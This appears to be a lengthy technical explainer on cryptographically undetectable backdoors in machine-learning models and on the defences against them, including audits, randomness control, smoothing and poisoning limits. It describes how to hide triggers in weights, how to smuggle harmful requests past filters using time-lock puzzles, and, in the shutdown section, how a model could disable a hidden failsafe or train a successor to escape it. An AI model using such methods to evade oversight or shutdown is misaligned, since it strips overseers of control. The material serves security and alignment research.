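Snoogle can't, for example, use an undetectable backdoor to make the classifier noticeably more generous to applicants from one city, because a measurable effect on ordinary inputs would reveal the backdoor. It can only change decisions on inputs that almost never occur unless someone with the key makes them, so the scheme needs an accomplice who submits the cleaned application.

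### A purpose hidden in random weights

To survive white-box inspection, a backdoor has to sit where the auditor expects to see random numbers. Random Fourier features, a learning method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, offer plenty of such places. The method trains a network with one hidden layer, in which each unit computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Here x is the application written as a list of d numbers, and gᵢ is a list of d weights drawn from the normal distribution. The product gᵢ · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The term bᵢ is a random shift between 0 and 1. The classifier approves the loan if a weighted sum of these features is positive. Training sets only the weights in that sum and leaves the hidden weights gᵢ as the random number generator produced them.

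Snoogle runs this algorithm faithfully on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers. Snoogle's key is a secret list of d numbers, s. Each gᵢ looks like an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, but gᵢ · s is always extremely close to a number halfway between two consecutive integers, such as 3.5 or −0.5.

Adding s to the application therefore moves each cosine by some number of full turns plus half a turn, which reverses its sign. If the value in the outer brackets was 0.1, for instance, the feature was cos(2π × 0.1) ≈ 0.81. With gᵢ · s = 3.5, the value becomes 3.6 and the feature −0.81. Since every feature changes sign, so does their weighted sum, and a rejection becomes an approval. (The match is only approximate, so the proof assumes that the final sum is never too close to zero.)

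Someone who knows s can verify the pattern immediately. Suppose s has 100 non-zero entries and a length of 20. For honest weights, gᵢ · s follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and about 2% of its values lie within 0.01 of a half-way point. For Snoogle's weights, practically all values do. The probability that a hundred honest units would all pass this check is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰.

Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the weight lists lie on thin parallel sheets at right angles to s. An auditor who doesn't know s doesn't know which direction to measure along, and in almost any other direction the weight lists appear to follow an ordinary bell curve. Some existing detectors search for directions in which the data vary unusually much, but they fail here because the sheets are so closely spaced that the variance along s is almost the same as in other directions.

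The proof of undetectability relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). A solver receives many random points y, each with a number z between 0 and 1. The solver has to decide whether the numbers z are also random, or whether each is the fractional part of γ(y · u) plus a small error, where u is a secret direction and γ is a known scale. In the second case, the points whose z is close to ½ form the pancakes.

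Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), including the hardest ones. Cryptographers believe that no such quantum algorithm exists, and they rely on this belief when designing encryption to withstand quantum computers.

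A tester who could recognise Snoogle's networks would refute the hardness assumption. A codebreaker with a batch of weights of unknown origin could use them as the hidden layer, run the honest training procedure on top, and show the finished network to the tester. The network would be honest if the weights were normal and backdoored if they came from the pancake distribution, so the codebreaker could use the tester's verdict to determine where the weights came from.

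An auditor who explained this network by the goal "predict which customers will repay" would count the hidden weights as noise, because the honest algorithm draws them at random and never adjusts them to the data. In Snoogle's network, the backdoor is entirely in these weights and not in the part that training shaped.

This backdoor is easy to replicate, unlike the signature one. The cleaned application is always x + s, so an employee who has both versions of one application can subtract them to get the key. Ordinary applications must almost never differ by s, or an auditor with a million of them could subtract them in pairs, about 500 billion in all, and try each difference as a key. Snoogle avoids this by drawing s at random, independently of the customers' data.

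Goldwasser and colleagues give a second white-box construction for networks of random ReLU units, which output gᵢ · x if it is positive and zero otherwise. The classifier approves an application if the average output exceeds a threshold. The planted weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that has few non-zero entries. Adding a multiple of that direction to a rejected application raises the average and gets it approved, but the backdoor can't turn an approval into a rejection.

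To detect the planted weights, an auditor would have to solve the sparse PCA problem, which asks whether a set of samples has extra variance along some unknown sparse direction. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem. Imagine 10,000 people, where a coin flip decides whether each pair are friends. The largest group of mutual friends will have about 20 members. If someone secretly picks 50 people and makes them all friends with each other, anyone who knows which people were picked can easily see the group, but researchers know of no efficient method that reliably detects groups far smaller than the square root of the population.

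The guarantee for ReLU networks is weaker than the one for Fourier features. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the tester's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. An auditor who has many networks from the same dishonest trainer might therefore gather evidence that no single network provides.

### Can anyone certify that a classifier is robust?

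Classifiers often make mistakes on inputs that someone has changed slightly to fool them. These inputs, called adversarial examples, are partly a consequence of geometry. Choi and Wu argue that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs made of n independent random bits, then almost every input is within a constant multiple of √n bit flips of a mistake. For 10,000 bits, that means a few hundred flips. A backdoor, by contrast, can work on every input with a number of flips that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

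A bank might want a certificate that its classifier has no adversarial examples within some small distance. Suppose an ideal training algorithm always produced such a robust classifier, and an efficient certifier approved the robust ones. If the algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, Snoogle can produce classifiers in which every input has an adversarial example, but which the certifier can't distinguish from honestly trained ones. The certifier must therefore approve both kinds almost equally often, so it either certifies classifiers that anyone with the key can fool or rejects classifiers that are robust.

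For certifiers that can only query the classifier, this conclusion holds for every training algorithm, because the signature backdoor works on all of them. For certifiers with white-box access, it holds only for training algorithms that have a known white-box backdoor. The conclusion also applies only to certifiers that judge the finished classifier as it stands. A bank can instead smooth the classifier's decisions by averaging over nearby inputs, or demand proof of how it was trained, including where the random numbers came from.

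### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to networks trained by any method, provided honest companies also scramble their networks before release. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

The scrambling they assume is indistinguishability obfuscation, which turns a program into another with the same behaviour. If two programs of equal length give the same output on every input, no efficient tester given a scrambled version of one can tell which of the two it came from.

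Such scrambling can hide a backdoor built from a pseudorandom generator. The construction starts with an honest network and adds a check that feeds part of the input into the generator and compares the output with a fixed string r. If r is a random 256-bit string and the generator's seeds have 128 bits, the probability that some seed produces r is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Almost certainly, then, no input passes the check, so the network behaves exactly like the original and no efficient tester can tell their scrambled versions apart. If r is instead the generator's output on a secret seed, an input containing that seed passes the check. No efficient tester can notice this change, because the generator's output looks random.

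Kalavasis and colleagues construct a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Cryptographers have candidates for both. But the backdoor's undetectability depends heavily on the choice of honest algorithm. If ordinary companies don't scramble their networks, a scrambled one is easy to spot, whether or not it has a backdoor.

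Hiding a trigger is harder in a language model's prompt, because text has no equivalent of the last digits of an income, which an applicant can change without anyone noticing. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume a steganographic function that can hide the trigger in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt for the model to read.

They describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave open whether a weaker tool than indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the constructions are far too inefficient for practical use and that even the honest networks in them are contrived.

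### How far the white-box results reach

The white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues use networks with a single hidden layer that stays random. Developers of modern networks also start from random weights, but then adjust all the layers through long training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive this training. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in their lecture notes *Backdoors in ML*, also describe the white-box results as covering a limited class of models.

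The planter also has to control the random numbers. If the bank supplied them and could verify that Snoogle used them, these constructions would fail. A proof that Snoogle ran the right algorithm on the right data is not enough, because Snoogle can do both and still plant the backdoor through its choice of random numbers. Tampering with random numbers is a realistic threat. Goldwasser and colleagues mention Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random number generator in which cryptographers found a possible backdoor. The theorems don't cover attackers who can only add examples to the training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues think existing detectors would probably catch such attempts.

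In his talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson called the 2022 paper important but said it has "technical issues" that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had recently pointed out. He did not specify the issues, and thought more work was needed to clarify the situation. Bogdanov and colleagues, who include Vafa, describe one problem and credit Christ and Gunn with finding it. In the construction based on CLWE, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides.

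The backdoor is still undetectable. If the outsider's method worked only on Snoogle's networks, running it would be a test for the backdoor, so it must work about equally well on honestly trained ones. But the method undermines the bank example, because Snoogle's customers could get their profiles cleaned elsewhere and the honest classifier was never robust. The original paper proved that nobody can detect the key in the weights, but did not check how much the key adds to what an outsider can already do. The signature construction avoids this problem when the original classifier is robust, because only the key-holder can then fool the backdoored one.

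Bogdanov and colleagues give a construction in which the key provably adds power, though it produces a different kind of error. Their networks begin with a fixed random layer that compresses n input numbers into m, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The planter knows a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, that the first layer maps almost to zero. An attacker could therefore add z to any input to get a very different input with nearly the same output. In a small experiment with pictures of clothing, the network's outputs for an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer together than its outputs for two ordinary pictures of ankle boots.

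A list like z exists in honest networks too. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, and a typical list produces 100 compressed values, each around 100 in size. Roughly a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ share of the lists make all 100 values smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, so we can expect some list to shrink the values about this much. If lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can find a list that shrinks them anywhere near as much. The planter has one because it chose z first and then drew weights to fit.

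The distributions of backdoored and honest networks are therefore nearly identical, and even an auditor with unlimited time can tell them apart only with an advantage of about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. In the example this is roughly 0.1, which is small but not negligible. Such an auditor could find a list like z by exhaustive search, but would find one in an honest network as well. A backdoored network and an honest one can even have exactly the same weights, and differ only in whether somebody knows the secret.

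### A hidden shutdown instruction

Developers could also use a backdoor to protect themselves. Aaronson imagines a model trained with a hidden failsafe, so that if it ever started killing people, its developers could give it the instruction "ROSEBUD456" and it would shut itself off. Cryptography would hide the instruction in the weights so well that even the model would need an astronomical amount of time to find it by examining itself. Like the bank, the model would be a tester with complete white-box access but limited time.

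The 2022 theorems don't provide this for today's language models, because their white-box part covers only the two simple kinds of network. A fixed phrase would also be easy to replicate, and once the developers had used it on one copy, any other copy that learned of this could prepare for it. A signed instruction that names a particular copy and date would avoid this problem, because seeing it wouldn't help anyone produce the next one.

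Aaronson's main objection is that a model may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. The model could pass its output through a program that replaces anything resembling a response to a shutdown command. Or it could train a second model with the same goals but without the hidden instruction. He leaves open the problem of defining an "unremovable" backdoor, one that a model could remove only by giving up capabilities that serve its goals.

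## What can an auditor still do when detection is infeasible?

An auditor can remove a hidden pattern without finding it. If the pattern is in a system's random numbers, the auditor can replace them. If a backdoor affects only rare inputs, the auditor can examine each input as it arrives, or work out an answer from the model's behaviour on other inputs, where the backdoor has no effect. Researchers have proved that these methods work under certain conditions, but none works for every model.

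### Replacing the random numbers

The shopping assistant's keyed policy differs from the honest one only in how it breaks ties, using the output of a pseudorandom function instead of a coin flip. An auditor who runs the assistant can make it break ties with the auditor's own coin flips. The assistant then follows the honest policy exactly, and a wholesaler with the key can predict only half of the ties. The auditor doesn't need to know whether there was a key, and the change doesn't make an honest assistant perform any worse.

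The same replacement removes a message that a language model's sampler has hidden in the wording of a text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) sets out the conditions. A trusted generator must produce the coin flips and bind them to the request, and the adversary must have no influence over them. Binding them to the request means that every rerun gives the same answer. Otherwise, an operator who can't choose the coin flips but can discard answers could rerun the request until a keyed function of the answer gives the ten bits they want to send, which takes about 1,000 attempts.

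Backdoors in random weights also depend on who draws the weights. In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, the planter draws the first layer's weights so that they map a secret list of numbers almost to zero. If someone else draws the weights, the planter has to search for such a list. In a small test with a layer that compresses 100 numbers into 10, the planted list produced an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached only 0.03. Controlling the random numbers doesn't remove such weak spots, but it means nobody starts out knowing where they are.

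Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to stop Snoogle, the dishonest company that trains the bank's loan classifier, from planting numbers in place of random ones. The bank can supply the random numbers, Snoogle can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest. It isn't enough for Snoogle to disclose its numbers, because planted ones look random too.

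The bank and Snoogle can generate a random string by flipping coins jointly. The bank picks a random string and sends Snoogle a sealed commitment to it, Snoogle announces its own string, and the bank opens the commitment. The joint string has a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 elsewhere. It is random if either party chose its string at random, because Snoogle couldn't see the bank's string before announcing its own, and the bank couldn't change its string after committing to it.

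The bank also has to check that Snoogle used these numbers. Training normally uses random numbers to decide which examples the model sees at each step. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) derives these choices from a seed that nobody can predict, so a verifier can rerun part of the training and get exactly the same result. An earlier scheme tolerated small discrepancies between the two runs, which attackers could exploit. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way for the trainer to commit verifiably to a seed before training.

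Goldwasser and colleagues point out that proving the whole computation correct takes considerably more work than the training itself. A more serious limitation is that the bank has to know which algorithm Snoogle should run. If the bank hires Snoogle for its expertise, Snoogle designs the algorithm and can build in a signature check that no choice of random numbers will remove.

The shopping assistant has a similar loophole. If its network itself computes the pseudorandom function and gives product A a probability of 1, the auditor has no coin flip to replace. Replacing the coin flips also can't remove a message that a model encodes by changing the probabilities of its words.

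### Judging one input at a time

An auditor may be unable to find a backdoor's trigger by searching, but an attacker must submit the trigger to use the backdoor, and the auditor then only needs to recognise it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation as a game, for functions that output 0 or 1 and belong to a known class, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

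1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and a clean function f from the class.
2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which pair it is.

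The defender sees the function's complete description, and can win half the time by guessing.

The attacker must choose f without knowing the trigger x*. Suppose each function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* could choose the clean function that returns 1 on x*, and a backdoored one that returns 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would almost always see a function that returns 1 on a random input, along with another input on which the function returns 0, so it could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

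The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class gives those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the rules "approve the loan if the income exceeds T", one for each threshold T, shatter a single applicant, because T can be above or below that person's income. They don't shatter any two applicants, because no threshold approves the lower earner and rejects the higher one. Their VC dimension is therefore 1.

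Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, a defender with unlimited computing time can win with a probability of at most

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

If ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can take d inputs that the class shatters, make them equally likely, and choose f's labels on them at random. Changing the label of x* affects a share 1/d of the inputs and produces another random labelling, so the defender cannot tell that anything has changed.

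If ε is much smaller, the defender can relearn the function. It labels m − 1 random inputs with the function it received, then uses only these examples to predict the label of the suspicious input. A method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth does this with an error rate of at most d/m when the labels are clean. A prediction that differs from the function's output suggests a backdoor.

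The labels come from a function that may have a backdoor, so a large sample might include an altered label. If the sample size m is about 1/(5ε), the chance of this is at most 1 in 5. The defender repeats the procedure with new samples and takes a majority vote, so a few predictions spoiled by altered labels don't change the result. For d = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs. With 2,000 votes, the proof guarantees that the defender loses at most about 0.02% of games.

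Christiano and colleagues explain that when ε is this small, a backdoored function must be a very unusual member of its class. Relearning produces a more typical function that agrees with the backdoored one on almost all inputs, but probably not on the trigger.

### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time, but the defender can replace it with any efficient learning algorithm. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an efficient algorithm can use random labelled examples to find a rule that is very likely to have a small error. This must hold for every distribution of examples and whichever function in the class produced the labels. Every efficiently PAC learnable class has an efficient defence, as long as ε is below one over a certain polynomial.

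Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence against backdoors, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker's clean function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a key. Once the attacker knows the trigger, x*, it "punctures" the key. The punctured key works on every input except x* and gives an efficient tester no useful information about the correct answer there. The backdoored function is an obfuscated program that uses the punctured key and has the wrong answer for x* written into it.

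The argument uses a hypothetical third program that contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x*. This program behaves exactly like the clean function, so no efficient defender can distinguish the obfuscated versions of the two. The defender also can't detect when the correct answer is replaced with the wrong one, because the correct answer looks like a random bit to anyone who has only the punctured key. So even with the full code and the one input out of 2ⁿ where the functions differ, the defender can do only negligibly better than guessing which function it has.

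Decision trees allow a much faster defence than relearning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and the trees have at most 1,000 leaves. The defender raises the alarm whenever an input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more. A random input reaches any particular leaf that deep with probability at most 2⁻³⁰, so fewer than one in a million ordinary inputs cause a false alarm.

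A trigger passes this check only if its leaf in the backdoored tree has a depth of 29 or less. Because the trigger is a random input, its leaf in the clean tree almost certainly has a depth of 29 or less too. The paths to the two leaves then depend on at most 58 bits in total. The trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those bits, which is at least a 2⁻⁵⁸ fraction of all inputs. If ε is smaller than this, the rules of the game don't allow such a backdoor. The check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

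Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer. They hope to find similar defences for other classes, but a simple check for unusual internal activity can fail. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so triggering the backdoor doesn't give any gate an unusual combination.

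The theorems don't protect the bank from Snoogle, because Snoogle designs its own triggers and a signed application isn't a random draw from ordinary applications. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the trigger at random also makes the game a weaker analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it seems to be in training.

If the bank has enough correctly labelled applications, it can protect itself against triggers of any kind by sometimes refusing to decide. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, describes a method from 2020. For each new application, the bank looks for two rules in the class that fit all its data but disagree about this application. If it finds such a pair, it refuses to decide. Otherwise, all the rules that fit the data give the same answer, which is correct if the class contains the correct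 rule. The bank rarely refuses to decide on ordinary applications. But it is now learning from its own data and no longer needs Snoogle's classifier.

### Repairing a model without detecting the backdoor

The bank might prefer to keep Snoogle's classifier and make any backdoor harmless. One way is randomised smoothing, which replaces the decision on an application with the average decision over random variations of the application. If a backdoor depends on the exact digits of the loan amount, most variations won't trigger it.

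An auditor can average a classifier's outputs over random variations of an application. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that if the variations have a typical size σ, changes to the application much smaller than σ barely affect the average, however the trainer designed the classifier. The average stays accurate if the correct decisions vary smoothly from one application to the next, but it loses accuracy as σ grows.

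The bank therefore has to know how much someone might change an application to trigger a backdoor. If the bank adds noise of up to $50 to the loan amount and Snoogle's customers change theirs by $500, smoothing guarantees nothing. Snoogle can also use an error-correcting code, so that the classifier still recognises a signature after the noise has altered some of its digits.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by querying the model at random points that needn't be near the suspicious input. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none.

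The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and computes

(x + u) + (y − u),

using P for all three operations. The result is correct if P is right all three times, which happens with a probability of about 0.85³ ≈ 61%. If the user repeats this 301 times with new values of u, the majority answer is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The user never finds out which inputs P gets wrong.

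This works because addition is randomly self-reducible, meaning that its value on any input can be computed from its values on random, related inputs. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes how to look for such relationships automatically, by running a program on random values and formally verifying the patterns found.

For machine learning, Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish global mitigation, which produces an entire clean model, from local mitigation, which produces a clean answer for one input. Both must use fewer resources than training a new model, or the bank could just train one. The repaired answers must also be essentially the same no matter which accurate model the attacker supplied. The bank can check the model's average accuracy with a few labelled examples, but it has to assume that the correct answers have a simple structure and that the attacker doesn't control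 them.

The global method works on functions of n bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether a subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. The method assumes that the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, in which every parity with a nonzero weight has a weight of at least some threshold τ. Any sufficiently accurate model, backdoored or not, must then give each of these parities a weight of at least τ/2.

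An algorithm based on the work of Goldreich and Levin, which is also used to construct pseudorandom generators, finds these parities by querying the suspect model. The bank then estimates the weights from its own labelled examples, without using the model, so the attacker's choices no longer matter. Without the suspect model, the bank would have to search a very large set of parities, since 1,000 bits have about 166 million parities of three bits alone. The proof assumes uniformly random inputs and covers functions that depend on only a few bits, as well as shallow decision trees.

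The simplest local method assumes that the correct answer is close to a linear function of n numbers, such as a house price that rises by a fixed amount for each square metre. To find the answer for an input x*, the bank picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates to x*. It repeats this with other lines and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the bank needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch requires labelled examples in proportion to n.

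Each of the two points, taken on its own, must be distributed like an ordinary input. Suppose the inputs fill a ball in 100 dimensions and x* is at the centre. Only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume lies within half its radius of the centre, so an attacker could corrupt the model's answers there without affecting its measured accuracy. If the bank picked points uniformly along a radius, half of them would fall in the corrupted region. The correct procedure picks nearly all of them close to the surface.

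Extrapolation also magnifies errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the clean one, the theorem requires a model with n input features to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. For a house price based on 100 features, a guarantee of $1,000 would require a model that is almost always right to within 50 cents. If the noise in the correct labels is benign, a better method reduces the error growth from a factor of about n to about n^0.9. It also prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer up or down. Another method covers polynomials of degree d, with errors growing by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ.

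Goldwasser and colleagues regard these results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could eventually work for real models. The function classes in their theorems are far simpler than a language model.

### Why a filter outside the model can fail

Companies often put a separate filter in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, a filter much faster than the model can't do this. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many processors in parallel.

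In the standard puzzle, the solver squares a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, where n is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. For t = 1 billion and a 2,048-bit n, the sender needs a few thousand multiplications, while the solver needs a billion squarings one after the other.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution so that the result looks like random bits. They then use these bits as the random input to a program that writes innocent prompts, which hides the request in a prompt that looks innocent. The model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. When it tries this on an ordinary prompt, it almost always gets nonsense and responds normally. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't reliably distinguish the two kinds of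 prompt.

Marinov and Fitzgerald explain why it makes sense to consider only filters weaker than the model. If a filter were equally capable, the company could use it in place of the model if it was trustworthy, and would have to align it as well if it wasn't. Ball and colleagues also prove a stronger result for a model that shares a secret key with the attacker, where one-way functions are enough to hide harmful prompts from every polynomial-time filter. If the model has a public key instead, public-key encryption is enough.

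A filter that rewrites prompts can fail too. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, an attacker can use the same technique to get a hidden request past a filter that makes only edits of that kind. Output filters can also fail when it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful, as with a complicated business plan. Ball and colleagues construct cases in which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones, even if it has more time than the model.

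The theorems concern models that someone has built to cooperate with the attacker. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the theorems don't show that an honestly trained model already responds to hidden requests.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee its safety, so black-box access isn't enough and auditors need to see the model's weights and architecture. This access would help with the model in their own proof, because anyone who reads its code can see the decoding procedure. A monitor inside the model could also read the request after the model had solved the puzzle.

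### Weights and training records

The white-box theorems show that access to the weights doesn't help against some backdoors. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gives a recent example, in which the attacker adds random noise to the weights of a trained image classifier and hides a sparse secret pattern in the noise. Distinguishing this classifier from one with only the noise is as hard as the sparse PCA problem. The noise alone doesn't change any decision that the original classifier makes by a sufficient margin.

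The proof compares two noisy classifiers. An auditor with a copy of the weights from before the attacker added the noise would see that someone had changed them, and could ask why. A record of how the developer trained the model can therefore reveal something that the finished weights don't.

Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about their obfuscated circuits. A defender with the original key K could compute the correct answer for the trigger and immediately see that the backdoored function gives a different one. They suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might also be enough to detect a trigger in a model otherwise too hard to understand.

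The auditor also needs to know that the record is genuine. Choi and colleagues propose protocols that let a trainer convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. One check relies on models temporarily overfitting to the examples they have been trained on, which helps the verifier test whether a given example was used in training. In experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every known attack on earlier schemes for verifying training.

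Even a genuine record may not expose a backdoor that Snoogle planted through its choice of random numbers, so the auditor also needs proof of where those numbers came from.

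## Could ordinary training produce structure of this kind?

In every case described so far, someone chose the key and built the keyed rule into the system. Training on labelled examples couldn't have produced such a rule, because it can only install rules that someone else could learn from the same number of examples. Some hidden structure is still possible, since training also uses random numbers and a capable model may already know a cipher. But the hidden behaviours that auditors have missed in experiments involved no cryptography.

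### Installing a rule means learning it

Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair triggers with the response they want. Blocking known triggers doesn't stop an attacker who can make new ones, so a defender needs the rule that determines whether an input is a trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) concludes that poisoning cannot install a rule that works like a digital signature, which would let the attacker produce triggers at will while preventing anyone else from working out the rule.

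Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, labels them with V, and trains a model to give the bad response on inputs labelled 1 and behave normally on the rest. V may affect the training only through these labels, so the network's design, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on V.

Suppose this works, and the finished model misses a share ε₁ of the triggers and gives the bad response to a share ε₀ of the other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training and expect an equally good model. To classify a new input, the defender gives it to this model and checks whether the bad response appears. The defender is wrong with probability

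ε₁ × Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ × Pr[V(x) = 0],

which is at most the larger of the two error rates.

The attacker's training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm for V, so efficient training on labels can install V only if some efficient algorithm can learn it. In that case, the defender can also reconstruct V from as many examples as the attacker used.

Suppose Snoogle tries to train the shopping assistant to follow the keyed policy by showing it a million ties, each labelled with the product the key selects. At best, the assistant memorises those ties. It can't match the key on new ties noticeably better than chance, because that would require learning a pseudorandom function, which no efficient algorithm can do. Replacing the labels with rankings of better and worse answers, as developers do when they train chatbots on human preferences, doesn't help, because Kaneko extends the theorem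 to any data that an efficient program could compute from the labelled examples.

### What four language models learned

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products, and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512, which happens half the time.

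In the easy version, one secret position had weight 1 and all the others had weight 0, so only one number mattered. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly. Defenders with the same number of labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. With only ten triggers, both sides performed at about chance.

In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker's models scored 50% or 51% on new inputs and the defenders 48% to 51%, so neither side did better than chance. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without finding the rule. The attacker kept the weights secret in both versions, so secrecy alone did not protect the easy rule.

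The hard rule comes from a family that cryptographers use, but a list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptographic security. The experiment therefore shows only that ordinary training fails to find the rule, and another efficient algorithm might still find it.

A second experiment used rules of the form "the input contains all of these k strings", with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each roughly triple the last. The typical attacker and the typical defender needed the same sample size or differed by one step. Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, gave a similar result. The attacker's average accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

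### What the theorem leaves open

These defenders started with labelled triggers. A company might get some from red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) or from investigating an incident, but an auditor who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor has none. Kaneko also tried a defender who searched the backdoored model for likely triggers and labelled them by the model's own responses. For one or two strings, this worked as well as true labels. For three to eight, it took about three times as many examples, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000. The search also required knowing the bad response, which a real auditor may have to guess.

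The theorem doesn't apply if information about the rule can reach the model through something other than the labels. An attacker can tamper with the random numbers used in training, as in the Fourier-features backdoor of 2022, or edit the weights directly. The attacker can also use the key to choose training inputs, so that the inputs carry information the labels don't. In the extreme case, a training document could state the key. The finished model could also consult an outside service that checks signatures. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than labels, and no known poisoning attack uses such a channel to make its trigger rule cryptographically hard to recover.

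Ordinary training uses random numbers, but nobody selects them to fit a secret. Random starting weights might still leave a trained network with a complicated tie-breaking rule that is hard to learn from examples. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because the rule would come from the random numbers and not from the labels. But nobody would have chosen the rule, so it would serve a purpose only by coincidence. An auditor with the weights could compute the assistant's choice in any tie by running the network.

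### Training in the role of the attacker

A model might also acquire a hidden purpose without anyone intending it. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training so that it can act differently later, once it detects signs that training is over. Those signs work like a trigger. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the paper on the run-time detection game, develops this comparison in a post on the work of ARC, the research group that released the paper. The game's clean function corresponds to a model that behaves well everywhere, and the backdoored function corresponds to the deceptive model.

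In the analogy, the training process is the attacker, because no person plants the behaviour. ARC acknowledges that an attacker with no restrictions always wins, but that any particular restriction may describe training poorly.

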